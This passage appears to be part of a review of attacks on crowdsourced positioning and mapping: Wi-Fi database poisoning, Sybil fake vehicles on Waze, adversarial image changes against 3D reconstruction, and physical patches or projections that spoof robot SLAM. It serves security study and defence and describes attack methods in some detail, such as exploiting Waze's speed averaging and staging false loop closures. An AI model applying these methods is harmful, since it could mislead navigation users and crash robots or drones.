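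The 2026 study proposes changes that would reduce this problem. Providers could delete entries more slowly and hold back sudden large moves until GPS or mobile-network data confirmed them. Once the false reports subsided, they could restore the legitimate coordinates that phones had reported most often, and if the conflict continued, they could return to the last stable location. They could also give more weight to devices with a long, consistent history. WiGLE told the researchers that it already rates users' credibility and looks for large anomalies, but newly registered users had still moved its entries. Google and Apple acknowledged the findings, and Google began an internal review.

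### Poisoned maps of a building

Indoor Wi-Fi maps hold more detail: for each position in a building, they record the signal strength of every access point detectable there, a list called a fingerprint. Contributors walk around with a phone. Its motion sensors trace their path, and software fits that path to the floor plan.

*Secure Crowdsourced Indoor Positioning Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reports attacks on the team's own prototype on one university floor measuring 135 by 35 metres. The team submitted three kinds of false walks. Some listed access points that didn't exist, some added noise to real readings, and some attached real readings to the wrong positions along the path. The prototype's average error was 2.48 metres before the attacks, which produced errors of up to 20 metres. The third kind was the most efficient, with about 40 walks doing as much damage as any number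 of the other kinds. The errors in those walks all pointed the same way, which is also what makes a group of false matches dangerous to RANSAC.

The proposed defence relies on a few trusted people, such as a shopping centre's employees, who walk the same corridors. It first rejects a walk if, on average, it includes too few of the access points that a trusted person detected at the same positions. The researchers set the minimum at 70%, and no walk with invented access points passed. It then scores how plausible the signal strengths are:

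S = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ log P(xᵢⱼ)

Here xᵢⱼ is the reported signal strength of access point j at position i, n is the number of positions, and P is the probability of that reading based on the trusted walks. A second score tests whether the signals rise and fall along the path as they should when someone walks past an access point. The two scores catch different fakes. For example, adding the same amount to every reading preserves the rise and fall but makes the individual strengths implausible.

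In each round of the main test, the system received 40 false walks and 2 honest ones, with a new trusted walk every second round. Under strict settings, it accepted only the two honest walks, and its error kept falling until it reached the prototype's normal level. This is impressive with 95% of the untrusted data false, but the strict settings admitted at most two walks per round, exactly the number of honest ones, which a real operator wouldn't know. Under the loosest settings, false walks got in and the error grew. An intermediate setting rejected every walk with a 10-metre offset, so large shifts were again easier to catch.

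### Fake vehicles on Waze and Google Maps

Majority rules depend on each report coming from a separate person. An attacker can get around this with Sybil accounts, which are many accounts or virtual devices run by one attacker to look like independent contributors. *Exploiting Social Navigation* (2014) found that such an attack on a location-based service needed few resources. Wang and colleagues later studied how far it could grow on Waze, a navigation app that estimates traffic from its users' movements.

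The researchers began with emulators, programs that imitate a whole phone, and gave them false GPS positions. A laptop could run only ten at once. They then wrote small programs that exchanged the same messages with Waze as the app did, and one server ran 1,000 of these virtual vehicles. On a rural Texas highway at night, the vehicles produced an hour-long traffic jam on the map, although they all shared one internet address. The researchers chose empty roads and watched for real users so they could stop if any came near.

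On an empty road, a single slow virtual vehicle was enough to create congestion. Where fast and slow vehicles were both present, the researchers inferred that Waze calculated the speed as

S = (v × larger group + average speed × smaller group) / all vehicles

where v is the speed of the larger group. Suppose two fake cars crawl along a highway at 10 mph while three real ones drive at 65. The average is 43 mph, and the formula gives 56.2. With three fake cars and two real ones, the average falls to 32 mph and the formula gives 18.8. Waze marked highways as congested below 40 mph, so one change in the majority turns a clear road into a jam. In a 50-minute test, three slow virtual cars kept a jam on the map against two fast ones.

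An attacker can poison traffic data using real devices. *Road Traffic Poisoning of Navigation Apps* (Raponi, Sciancalepore and colleagues, 2020) recounts how Simon Weckert pulled 99 second-hand phones through Berlin in a handcart in February 2020, and Google Maps changed the road from green to red. The phones and their locations were real, but Google wrongly inferred that there were 99 vehicles. Checking that each phone was genuine would therefore not have detected the attack.

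Raponi and colleagues suggest comparing GPS with other phone sensors, looking for sudden mass movements, and consulting roadside sensors that the attacker doesn't control. They did not test these measures, and they accept that an attacker can falsify sensor readings and that colluding devices can raise one another's trust scores. *On the Impact of Sybil-based Attacks on Mobile Crowdsensing for Transportation* (Söderhäll, Alimadadi and Papadimitratos, 2025) examines the effects of Sybil attacks on navigation apps.

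### Using encounters to find fake devices

Wang and colleagues proposed detecting virtual vehicles by checking whether they are physically near real ones. When two phones appear to be close together, the server instructs one to broadcast a random code over Wi-Fi and the other to report what it receives. In road tests at about 65 mph, the exchange succeeded 98% of the time at distances under 80 metres and less than 10% of the time beyond 140 metres.

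Over time, the successful exchanges form a network of devices that have met. Virtual vehicles can claim to have met one another, but they can connect to honest users only through phones that the attacker physically carries. The SybilRank algorithm starts from a few trusted points in this network, such as known public Wi-Fi hotspots, and calculates where short random walks are likely to end. Few walks reach the virtual vehicles because the attacker has few links to honest users, so those vehicles get low scores.

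The researchers simulated 10,000 honest users and 1,000 fakes. When the fakes were connected through one real phone, a randomly chosen fake ranked below a randomly chosen honest user more than 98% of the time. The attacker needed at least 500 real phones to reduce this to 50%, the level of chance. Small groups of fakes were harder to find, with a figure of 90% for 20 fakes. The simulation used an artificial network based on typical patterns of human contact because no suitable public data existed.

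The method works better for traffic apps than for scans, because drivers pass one another all day with the app open, while two people who scan the same statue may come weeks apart and never meet. It also limits only the number of devices, and Weckert's phones could have collected genuine encounters with every passing driver.

### What carries over to images

Anyone can copy a Wi-Fi identifier exactly, so a Wi-Fi provider mostly has to judge reports by counting them. A visual scan contains thousands of features that have to fit together in space, and software can compare them with older images of the place. An operator with one good older scan of a square can therefore judge a new scan by its content. Indoor fingerprints fall between these cases, which helps explain how a few trusted walks could expose so many false ones.

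This advantage depends on finding the right images to compare. Two reports that place the same Wi-Fi identifier in different towns conflict automatically because they refer to the same database entry. A scan submitted with another town's coordinates, like the swapped sequences on Mapillary, enters the map far from the correctly located scans of the same place. To detect the false location, the operator has to search the rest of the map for matching images or already have images of the claimed location.

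Honest data is also likely to be scarcer for visual positioning. Phones send Wi-Fi reports to Google and Apple automatically, but somebody has to decide to make a scan. WiGLE is the closest counterpart to an open image map because people upload to it deliberately. Nine weeks after the attack on WiGLE ended, honest uploads had shifted only seven of the ten entries at the housing complex, and those were still within about 80 metres of the false location. On a street that someone scans once a year, no earlier scan would contradict a false first scan, and the honest scan that followed would look wrong because it conflicted with the map.

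## How manipulated images damage a reconstructed map

Apart from the inserted stop sign, the false uploads to Mapillary in 2024 paired genuine pictures with wrong coordinates. An attacker can instead alter the pictures to introduce errors into the reconstruction. Researchers have tested such attacks on several stages of the process, from matching features to fitting a Gaussian splat, and on neural networks that do most of the reconstruction in one step.

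All of these experiments ran reconstruction software on standard research images, and none tested a deployed positioning service. Most measured the visual quality of the rendered images, but a VPS's accuracy depends on how far the estimated camera positions shift. Their relevance to a VPS is therefore partly inferred.

### Images that no longer match

SfM cannot match a window corner between two images if its descriptor differs too much between them. An image with too few matches gets no pose and is missing from the map. Researchers call images that get a pose "registered".

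Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) caused this failure deliberately in *PoInit-of-View*. Common descriptors summarise how brightness changes around a feature. The attack adjusted pixels to make those changes differ as much as possible between altered and unaltered images of the same place. It could change each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, about 6% of the range.

The researchers made subtle changes to 60% of the views and ran COLMAP, a widely used SfM program. On Tanks and Temples, a benchmark of real indoor and outdoor scenes, the share of images registered fell from 93.5% to 24.3%. Random noise reduced it only to 91.2%. As an upper limit on the possible damage, the researchers also masked the features completely, which left 22.8% of the images registered, only slightly fewer than the subtle changes did.

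Since 40% of the images were unaltered and only 24.3% registered, many genuine images must have failed too. This is probably because SfM joins images through their neighbours. Suppose 30 photographs run along a street and each overlaps only with the next few. If the middle photographs stop matching, the software can't connect the two ends, even though every photograph at the ends is genuine.

The paper's analysis suggests why a modest change can have such a large effect. Let Δ be the amount by which the difference in brightness patterns exceeds a threshold for genuine views. If η is the share of matches that survive, its expected value satisfies

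E[η] ≤ exp(−αβΔ)

Here β describes how strongly the descriptor reacts to brightness changes, and α describes how rarely a descriptor ends up close to its old value by chance. If some Δ halves the bound, twice that Δ cuts it to a quarter. The formula depends on an assumption about how descriptors vary, but the measurements followed a similar pattern. Small changes did little damage, the damage rose sharply above 12/255, and reconstruction failed almost completely at 32/255.

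The reconstruction of one scene, an auditorium, fell from 298 registered cameras to 7, and from about 73,000 points to 9,000. Its reprojection error nevertheless improved, so an operator who compared maps by that error alone would choose the damaged one. The software calculates the error only from the sightings it keeps, which excludes images that fail to register. For example, if nine images have an average error of 1 pixel and a tenth has an error of 0.4, the overall average is 0.94. If the nine fail to register, the average drops to 0.4.

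The attack has a practical difficulty that the main results don't reflect. To calculate the changes, Wang and colleagues fitted their own splat to the scene and used the unaltered views as a reference, so an outsider would need similar pictures of the place. Mapillary's images are public, but if a service keeps its scans private, an attacker would have to film the place and hope the footage resembled what honest contributors had sent. A service that shrinks or recompresses uploads might also weaken such a fine pattern.

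### False matches that agree

Reconstruction can also fail because the software finds too many matches. This happens without any attacker when a building has two similar sides. The software matches windows on the north front with windows on the south front, and the map shows one wall where there should be two. The geometric check after matching doesn't help much, because the two fronts have the same shape.

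In *Doppelgangers* (2023), Cai and colleagues trained a neural network to judge whether two images show the same surface or different surfaces that look alike. They used landmark photographs from Wikimedia Commons labeled with their viewing direction, such as north or south. Removing the look-alike pairs before running structure from motion (SfM) produced correct models of difficult landmarks.

*Doppelgangers++* (Xiangli, Cai and colleagues, 2024) found that this first classifier was unreliable on ordinary streets and office buildings. Even a few wrong pairs can be enough to spoil a reconstructed model. The paper traces part of the problem to the matching software, which is designed to find as many matches as possible and gives little weight to evidence against a match, such as a doorway that appears on only one of the two façades.

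A new classifier for detecting look-alike images was trained partly on images from a collection of 258,000, taken at 149 sites with rough GPS positions and compass directions. A pair was labelled a look-alike if the two images had many consistent matches but their cameras had stood far apart. The classifier uses internal features of MASt3R, a neural network that reconstructs a scene from two images. MASt3R's own output often merged look-alike surfaces, but its internal features held enough information to tell them apart. The new classifier was more accurate than the earlier one on both landmarks and everyday scenes.

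An attacker could exploit these accidental failures by submitting unedited photographs that falsely link two similar façades. A moderator would have trouble distinguishing such photographs from a contributor's mistake. None of the experiments covered here deliberately tested this. The classifier should help, but it was trained on accidental look-alikes, and an attacker could search for pairs that it gets wrong.

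*PatchPoison* (Wadekar, Bachina and colleagues, 2026) creates false matches by adding a small checkerboard to the same corner of every image. The squares produce strong features that match from one image to the next, always at the same pixel positions. Real features move across the image when a camera turns, so these matches are all consistent with a camera that never turned, and RANSAC may accept them. A date stamp or a car's bonnet at the bottom of every dashcam frame could cause similar false matches by accident.

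The patch's stated purpose is privacy: someone who posts pictures of their home could add it to stop strangers from using the pictures to build a 3D model. A saboteur might use the same tool, as might a resident who would prefer a map of their courtyard to be useless.

The main tests used eight computer-generated objects, each in images of 800 by 800 pixels. The measure was PSNR, a score in decibels (dB) for how closely a rendered picture matches the original. Clean images scored 33.0 dB. A patch 12 pixels wide reduced the score to 18.1 dB, and larger patches reduced it only slightly more, to a minimum of 15.8 dB at 148 pixels. The score recovered a little at 200 pixels because the splat began to reproduce the checkerboard.

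The share of images with a patch mattered much more than its size.

| Share of images altered | Average PSNR (dB) | Standard deviation across scenes (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0 | 3.3 |
| 5% | 32.1 | 3.2 |
| 10% | 29.7 | 7.9 |
| 25% | 22.5 | 6.1 |
| 50% | 15.2 | 3.7 |
| 75% | 16.5 | 5.9 |
| 100% | 15.7 | 3.4 |

At 5% the attack had almost no effect. At 10% the average fell only slightly, but the results varied more than twice as much, so a few scenes were probably badly damaged while the rest were fine. Damage became severe and fairly consistent at 50%.

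The patch was weaker on photographs of real places, where it blended into the textured background. With a patch 2% as wide as the image, the score was still 30.6 dB. It fell to 15.6 dB with a patch a quarter of the image's width, which anyone would notice. A street has thousands of genuine features that compete with the patch, so the results on isolated objects probably overstate the threat to a positioning map. An operator could also discard features that stay at the same pixels while everything around them moves.

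### Damage to a splat after SfM

In *StealthAttack*, Ke, Xie and colleagues (2025) tried to make a false object, such as a car, appear in a splat from one chosen viewpoint. Their simplest method, editing the picture taken from that viewpoint, failed in all seven scenes. The other pictures didn't show the object there, so the optimiser removed it as an error.

The researchers then placed coloured points directly into the optimiser's initial point cloud, where the other cameras had a poor view. This worked in six of the seven scenes, and in all seven when they also added noise to the other pictures early in training, which weakened the evidence that the car was not there. But a member of the public who uploads images cannot edit the server's initial points or add noise to other people's photographs, so the relevant result for that attacker is zero successes in seven scenes.

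Overlapping pictures gave further protection. In one set of scenes, the PSNR of the false object was 29.9 dB from the least covered viewpoint and 17.5 dB from the most covered. In an example scene, the object mainly affected views within five degrees of the chosen one, a range that a moving robot would soon leave. None of this protects against an object that an attacker edits consistently into several images, like the false stop sign on Mapillary.

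*Poison-Splat* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that increases the memory and time needed to make a splat. The optimiser adds more blobs where the existing ones can't reproduce fine detail. The attack adds fine texture to the images, consistent from view to view, so the optimiser keeps adding blobs.

Altering every image by at most 16/255 increased a splat of a room from 1.5 million blobs to 7.1 million. Peak memory on the graphics card rose from 12.3 to 46.2 gigabytes (GB), and training time rose from 25 to 48 minutes. With no limit on the changes, memory use for a model ship rose from 3.7 GB to 81 GB, about all the card had.

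Simple defences greatly reduced image quality. Capping the room at 2 million blobs kept memory use near its normal level but lowered the PSNR from 29.1 to 19.0 dB. In another scene, smoothing the images first lowered it by roughly 10 dB.

This attack doesn't change the camera poses, so a positioning map made of SfM points should still work. The attack is more likely to harm a service that makes splats for the public, because its servers could slow down or run out of memory. If the same servers also update the positioning map, those updates could be delayed.

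### Networks that reconstruct a scene in one pass

Some newer models produce a 3D scene from a few images in a single pass through a neural network. This is much faster than the usual sequence of matching, SfM and optimisation, but the operator has no list of matches to inspect and no RANSAC step to discard the bad ones. Wadekar and colleagues suggest that learned methods may resist their checkerboard because these methods don't match individual features in the usual way. But two attacks from 2026 exploit weaknesses in the networks themselves.

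*AdvSplat* (Qiao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) attacked three networks that produce splats from two images. The attacker could only submit images and look at the output. The attack tried many small changes and moved towards those that made the output worse. In one test scene, the PSNR was 23.7 dB with changes of at most 2/255, 6.0 dB at 4/255, and 4.4 dB at 8/255, by which point the picture was severely degraded.

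At 16/255 the score rose to 7.2 dB even though the picture was worse, because the output had turned almost white and the original contained many nearly white pixels. The auditorium's reprojection error also improved while its reconstruction got worse.

The attack took at least 400,000 queries for one pair of images, because each of its 10,000 rounds tried at least 40 variations. A commercial service would probably notice that many queries, or at least charge a lot for them. Images altered to mislead one network had little effect on another, so the attacker needs access to the network that the operator uses.

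*Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (Song, Luo et al., August 2026) reports a much faster attack. It targets VGGT, which estimates the points, the depth in each image and the camera poses together from a set of images. The researchers trained a second network to alter all the images in a set at once. Training took about 20 days on one consumer graphics card and required full access to VGGT. The trained network could then alter a new set of images in half a second or less.

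The altered images made VGGT's points collapse towards the origin of its coordinate system. Chamfer distance, a measure of the damage based on how far each point lies from the nearest point in the correct cloud, was 2.05 with 25 images of an object, compared with 0.67 for random noise. Using one fixed pattern for every image did no more damage than noise. Adding more images gave no protection, because the attacker altered all of them.

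The second network was trained only to disrupt the points, but VGGT's depth estimates and camera poses also got worse because VGGT computes all three from the same internal features. For visual positioning, the damage to poses matters most. These attacks change the images sent to a model that has not been tampered with, whereas a backdoor is hidden in the model itself.

### How many images an outsider could control

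The table compares what the attackers had in these experiments.

| Source | Share of images altered | Other access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 60% | Unaltered images of the scene | Most cameras missing from the map |
| Wadekar and colleagues | 5%, 25% or 50% | None | Almost no effect, erratic damage or severe damage |
| Ke and colleagues | One edited view, with noise added to the rest | The initial points and the training process | A false object visible from one viewpoint |
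| Lu and colleagues | 20% or 100% | Clean images and poses for the scene | Little extra memory, or up to nine times as much with small changes |
| Qiao and colleagues | 100% of two images | At least 400,000 queries | Rendered pictures collapse |
| Song and colleagues | 100% of up to 25 images | The full model | Points collapse and poses get worse |

Lu and colleagues justify assuming full control by arguing that a data set usually shows a single object or scene from different angles. That makes sense for a service where each customer uploads their own images, but it is less convincing for a shared map, where the attacker's images are mixed with other people's. When the researchers altered only 20% of the room's images, memory use rose from 12.3 to 12.6 GB, and at 40% it reached 14.5 GB.

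How much work would it take to reach a given share? If a place has h honest scans of similar length, an attacker who wants a share q of the total has to add

n = qh / (1 − q)

Mapping companies don't publish how many scans each place has, so these numbers are illustrative. Suppose a fountain in a busy square has 200 genuine scans. An attacker would need to add 67 false scans to make up about 25% of the total, or 300 to make up 60%. The attacker could send that many through Sybil accounts, but a sudden rush of scans of one fountain should be easy to notice. At a back entrance with two genuine scans, three false ones are enough to make up 60%. Where nobody has scanned before, the first contributor controls the whole map of that place.

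The operator's rules can change these numbers a great deal. To keep its map fresh, a service might use only the ten latest scans of each place. Six false scans would then make up 60% of the scans used, even at the fountain. A service might instead reconstruct each scan separately before merging it with the map. An attacker who sends images that don't match would then mostly ruin their own scan and leave the honest ones intact.

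A small share of the images overall can also be a large share in one place. If an attacker supplies 5% of the images of a square, those could include every image of one side passage. The experiments with partial poisoning spread the altered images around a single scene. Lu and colleagues chose theirs at random and noticed that the results at higher shares depended on which views they had picked. An attacker who chose the few images connecting two parts of a map might do more damage than these averages suggest, especially since a few false pairs can spoil a model. The 5% and 20% results therefore don't establish a safe limit.

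### Collapsed maps and shifted maps

A collapsed map is fairly easy to recognise because most of its cameras are missing, it has far fewer points than before, and the system cannot compute a pose for test photographs. Checks before release should catch it, and the operator can keep using the previous version. The attack does lasting harm mainly where there is no previous version, or where the street has changed so much that the old one no longer works.

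A shifted map is more dangerous because it can look correct, with all its cameras, plenty of points and a normal reprojection error. None of the six image attacks was designed to produce one. The closest evidence comes from accidental failures caused by look-alike buildings, which can leave a dense, tidy model with part of the building in the wrong place.

Images alone don't fix a map's position on Earth, so an attacker would probably need false GPS tags or a false link to another part of the map to shift it. Suppose the operator positions a reconstruction by averaging the GPS tags of its images. If a fraction f of the tags are wrong by the same distance d in the same direction, the whole map moves by f × d. If 10% of the tags are wrong by 20 metres, the map moves 2 metres, enough to put a delivery robot in the road instead of on the pavement. A method that discards outliers would probably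 ignore the false tags while they were a minority, but it could move the map by the full 20 metres if they became the majority.

Xiangli and colleagues developed a test that can expose some of these errors. They took Mapillary images from around a building and used the finished model to estimate where each camera had stood. They then rotated, scaled and shifted the estimated positions to fit the images' GPS coordinates as well as possible. The score is the share of registered images whose two positions agree after this fit. If the model has separate parts, the score is

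IR = Σ Iᵢ / Σ Tᵢ

where Iᵢ is the number of images that agree in part i, and Tᵢ is the number registered there. In one model spoiled by look-alike surfaces, the estimated cameras had all ended up on one side, so few agreed with their coordinates. After the classifier had removed the false pairs, the cameras lined up much better.

This score is meant to find models with the wrong shape. It would not detect a correctly shaped map that was 20 metres too far east, because the fit would shift it back. To find that error, an operator would have to compare the fitted position with the map's stored position, using GPS tags that did not come from the attacker.

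## Altered landmarks and objects placed in the scene

An attacker can also alter the physical place instead of the images. An honest contributor or a passing robot then films the altered scene with correct coordinates and an unmodified device, so the upload contains nothing false for a check to detect. The alteration can prevent a camera from finding a match in the map, make it match the wrong place, or become part of the map and mislead later users.

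Most of the evidence comes from robots that use simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM), which builds a map as the robot moves and uses that map to locate the robot. Researchers usually test ORB-SLAM, a family of open-source programs. ORB-SLAM matches features and minimizes reprojection error much as a VPS does, but each robot builds its own map as it drives.

### Hiding what the camera needs

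In *Controllable Spoofing Attacks on Visual SLAM in Robotic Vehicles* (2025), Xu, Deng and colleagues tested scene changes on three SLAM programs. They used four public collections of footage and repeated each attack 20 times. They then tried the attacks on a real ground robot running ORB-SLAM3 at their university. Their attacker knew the robot's route in advance and had filmed it with a similar camera.

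In footage of a highway, one added object hid 7 of the 16 matches the software was using. The remaining 9 were too few to keep tracking, so the software searched its map to find its position again. In a real corridor, a robot carrying a sheet of white paper pulled in front of another robot and left it with fewer than ten map points. The robot behind needed about 12 seconds to recover its position.

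How much an attacker must cover depends on the place. In a dark hall where most of the map points lay on bright windows, covering a few of them was enough. Scenes with scattered points were harder to disrupt. Gkeka, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms*, found a similar contrast when they altered the camera images digitally. Tracking failed in about 76% of frames in one indoor sequence, but the same attacks never broke tracking in another, filmed around cluttered desks.

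### Places that look alike

Perceptual aliasing occurs when software confuses two different places that look alike, such as two hotel corridors. *Modeling Perceptual Aliasing in SLAM via Discrete-Continuous Graphical Models* (Lajoie, Hu and colleagues, 2018) describes it as one of the main causes of SLAM failure in real-world use. As with identical façades, the wrong matches are consistent with one another.

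*Topometric Autonomous Vehicle Localization by Combining Visual Embeddings and Feed-Forward 3D Models* (2026) describes a place recognition failure caused by window blinds. The map and test images were both taken on cloudy days, but with the blinds in different positions. For a run of frames, the map contained an image taken nearby, but none of the nine images that place recognition returned came from the right location. Pose estimation could then produce a plausible pose in the wrong part of the map. The researchers chose this run because it was difficult, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen.

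Their proposed remedy uses the vehicle's recent locations to choose which images to compare. A phone that has just opened an app has no such history, so it has to rely on GPS to rule out similar places elsewhere.

### How one false closure bends a whole map

A robot's position estimate drifts as small errors accumulate. When the robot returns to a place it has already mapped, the software can recognise the place, measure the drift and correct the whole estimated route, a process called loop closure. In a false loop closure, the software wrongly matches the robot's current location to a mapped place, and the correction introduces errors into the route.

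A simplified version of the correction chooses the positions that minimize

E = Σ ‖(xⱼ − xᵢ) − zᵢⱼ‖²

where xᵢ and xⱼ are two estimated positions and zᵢⱼ is the measured displacement between them. Suppose a robot drives 100 metres down a straight street in one-metre steps, then falsely recognises its starting point. The closure adds a measurement that the first and last positions are zero metres apart. Keeping the street straight gives an error of 100², or 10,000. Shrinking every step to about a centimetre reduces the total to about 99, because many small errors cost less than one large one when squared. The software would therefore squash the street to a length of about one metre.

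Real programs also adjust the robot's heading, so they could instead turn each step by 3.6 degrees and bend the street into a ring about 32 metres across. Either way, the false closure moves places that the robot had mapped correctly.

*AEROS* (2021) describes two kinds of defence. Software can filter out doubtful loop closures before optimisation, or use an optimiser that gives less weight to measurements that don't fit. The second approach is more general, but a group of false closures that support one another is harder to outweigh. *ROVER* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the robot's trajectory to check closures in repetitive surroundings. A jump of 100 metres should look suspicious in such a check, but a jump of 3 metres after a long drive could look like an ordinary drift correction, so small errors are again likely to be harder to catch.

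### Deliberate false closures

In 2022, Ikram and colleagues showed that an attacker could use a highly textured patch to cause false loop closures. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation* (Malone, Claxton and colleagues, 2025), the patch worked on ORB-SLAM without any access to the robot's software, and an attacker could add it to the images or place it in the real scene. The false closures distorted the map so badly that navigation failed. Ikram and colleagues proposed giving robots a database of attacked images so they could reject similar closures. That would help against known patches, but an attacker could presumably design a new one.

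Xu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a systematic review of attacks on robots' sensors, made the mapping software ORB-SLAM2 treat two places that looked quite different as the same place. The places were a T-intersection and a straight road from KITTI, a standard collection of driving footage. The researchers copied small, detailed objects from the road scene into the intersection and added matching patches to both, keeping their relative sizes and positions. This produced 34 pairs of matched visual features, enough for ORB-SLAM2 to accept a loop closure, meaning that it judged the car had returned to a place it had already mapped. When the simulated car reached the intersection, the software moved the car's estimated position to the straight road.

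ORB-SLAM2 groups matches by how much each feature appears to have rotated and keeps the largest groups. This removes scattered errors, but false matches between copies of the same object tend to show the same rotation, so they can pass the check. The experiment was a single example in a simulator, and the review called for physical tests.

In their 2025 experiments, Xu and colleagues put identical patterned whiteboards in two similar parts of an outdoor corridor with long white walls. When the robot reached the second whiteboard, it computed its position as still in the first area and produced a wrong map. The bare walls probably helped because they had few features to distinguish the two areas. The researchers had difficulty creating false closures in two collections of recorded footage, each filmed in a single hall, because they could find few similar places to link.

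Attackers can also disguise their patterns, as Chen, Wang and colleagues did in *Adversary is on the Road* (2024) by hiding patches on common objects.

### Moving pictures and drones

A moving image can shift a position estimate without causing a false loop closure. If most of the visible points move downwards together, the software calculates that the camera is rising. In *Evaluating the End-to-End Impact of False Localization Attacks on vSLAM-Based Autonomous Drones* (2025), Ebine, Nomoto and colleagues projected moving patterns in front of a stationary camera for 30 seconds and ran ORB-SLAM3 on the images. The estimated position moved by as much as 252 metres with the screen 80 centimetres away, and by 124 to 156 metres with the screen 1.3 metres away.

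In a simulated version of the test, the effect generally weakened when the screen filled less than about half of the view. When it filled 54%, two patterns moved the estimate by 81 and 88 metres. At 46%, the software lost track with one of them, but the other still moved the estimate by 93 metres. Below roughly half, the stationary surroundings provide most of the evidence, although some patterns contain more usable features than others.

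The drone flight was simulated. The drone flew through a warehouse towards a screen 9 metres high and 12 metres wide. The video on the screen made the drone appear to rise, so its controller steered it down, and it ended up about 70 metres below its starting point. It had taken off from the ground, so the simulation evidently let it pass through the floor. A real drone would have hit the floor almost at once, so the 70 metres should be read as a measure of the steering error. The controller was also simple, and Ebine and colleagues accept that commercial drones may combine several sensors in ways that resist the attack.

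Earlier work on drones used still patterns. *Physical Passive Patch Adversarial Attacks on Visual Odometry Systems* (Nemcovsky, 2022) describes a single patch that disrupted motion estimates on routes it was not designed for. In simulation, the errors also pushed a vehicle off course.

In 2025 tests by Xu and colleagues, a moving projection caused a real collision. They projected a tree onto a wall, left it there until the robot had mapped the tree's features, and then moved it to the right. The robot's position estimate shifted sideways, and the robot hit the wall on its left while trying to correct its course. The researchers think a vehicle waiting at a red light would be vulnerable for similar reasons. At ten images per second, an error could build up over 600 to 900 frames during a wait of 60 to 90 seconds.

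### Objects that become part of the map

ORB-SLAM keeps a new map point only if the camera continues to see it often enough over the next three keyframes, the selected images that the system stores for mapping. This filters out points on a person walking past, but points on a van parked for the afternoon can pass the test as easily as points on a wall.

A plain white van can also erase map points. When Xu and colleagues added one to highway footage, the number of points at one spot fell from 56 to 21. In a test with the real robot, they put a traffic cone and a patterned whiteboard in front of bare laboratory walls between the robot's first and second visits. The new objects added so many points that the robot failed to recognise its starting place and missed a genuine loop closure.

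Some patterns could interfere with reconstructing a place from genuine photographs. *Kaleidoscopic Background Attack Disrupting Pose Estimation with Multi Fold Radial Symmetry* (Ding, 2025) describes a disc whose pattern looks similar from many directions. With the disc in the background, neural networks estimated the camera's position less accurately, both in edited images and in physical scenes. If someone laid such a disc around a statue, every genuine scan of the statue would include it.

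*Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) studies attacks on networks that draw lanes, crossings and road edges from a car's cameras. In a small feasibility test, the researchers copied computer-designed patterns onto a real road by hand in chalk and filmed them with a camera on a car's roof. The network drew a pedestrian crossing around the car and a piece of road edge, neither of which existed. The copies were rough, so the general shape of the pattern apparently mattered more than its details. The test altered the drawn road layout, not the car's estimated position.

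### Place recognition and aerial images

Recent work on place recognition still relies mostly on digital attacks. Many systems save space by compressing each image summary into a short code. In *Adversarial Attacks on Robot Localization Systems via Deep Feature Perturbation*, Li and Shang (2026) made small changes to query images that changed their codes, so the system retrieved images of unrelated places. They tested real robotic systems, but their attacker had full knowledge of the network and altered the image after the camera had taken it. An attacker who can only put a poster on a wall has much less control over the image.

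Drones that match their view with satellite images seem to lack physical tests too. One such system, *SatFix* (2026), estimates a drone's position and heading in a satellite map directly from one or a few oblique photographs. But *ReLATE* (2026) notes that most evaluations in this field assume clean images.

A physical attack would probably be harder against a camera high above the ground. A camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and an image of 1,000 by 750 pixels, pointing straight down from 100 metres, covers 100 by 75 metres of ground. To fill half the view, an attacker would have to cover 3,750 square metres, about half a football pitch. A one-metre board would be only 10 pixels wide. Over a desert or a snowfield with few other features, an attacker might not need to fill half the view, but would still need a much larger object than in a corridor.

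### Telling an attack from ordinary change

A picture of a parked van does not show why the driver left it there. Landmarks also change for ordinary reasons, as when scaffolding covers façades, trees lose their leaves, and advertising screens change every few seconds. Weather interferes too. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (Hefny, Dantu and Ko, 2026) uses simulated fog and rain to find the severity at which SLAM programs fail.

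A deliberate attack differs from ordinary changes to a scene mainly because the attacker chooses where and when to make the change. Suppose one street segment in a hundred depends on a single shopfront for most of its matches. A delivery van that parks at random has about a 1% chance of stopping in such a segment, while an attacker who has studied the street can go straight there. Failure rates measured under ordinary conditions can therefore greatly underestimate the success rate of a deliberate attack.

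The same unusual pattern in two places, or a change that appears just before a robot arrives, is suspicious but not proof of an attack. An advertiser, for example, may put the same poster in every bus shelter in a city. A few attack methods have no obvious everyday counterpart. Xu and colleagues mention an earlier attack that used 74 infrared lights in a parking lot, which a camera could detect but people could not.

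A system cannot use images alone to distinguish an attack from an accident when the same ordinary object could explain both. Often it doesn't need to, because a robot that can no longer match its images to the map should stop or use another sensor whether a builder or a saboteur covered the wall. The cause matters more to the operator afterwards, since a new scan fixes the map after building work but may record the next alteration if an attacker returns.

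### What would differ in a shared map

Nine of the attacks above altered a real or simulated scene, but none targeted a shared VPS map. Six targeted SLAM programs, which robots use to build their own maps: the infrared-light attack, the attacks in the two studies led by Xu, and those of Ikram and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Ebine and colleagues. The other three affected a drone's motion estimates, pose estimates from sets of photographs, and a road layout a car draws as it drives.

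A VPS normally compares the camera image with a map made earlier. A new object can hide landmarks, but it can't produce a match unless it resembles something already mapped. A GPS reading also limits the search to nearby places, so a copy of a landmark from another district usually wouldn't fool the system, but a copy of one from across the street still could. The false position would affect the device that sent the query but wouldn't distort the shared map, unlike a false loop closure, which distorts a robot's own map.

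The shared map becomes vulnerable when the operator adds new scans. Software has to decide which scans show the same place, much as a robot does in loop closure, and a false link could distort the map for everyone. An operator has more time and data to check these links than a moving robot does, including other people's scans and GPS tags. Asking for confirmation from a second, unrelated contributor would have helped against the false stop sign on Mapillary, but it doesn't help when the altered object is really there, because every honest visitor will confirm it.

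*AdvScene* (2026) argues that tests of physical patches should measure the range of viewing conditions in which the patches work. A patch that works from only one angle might affect a robot on a fixed route but few users of a public map, because they approach from many directions.

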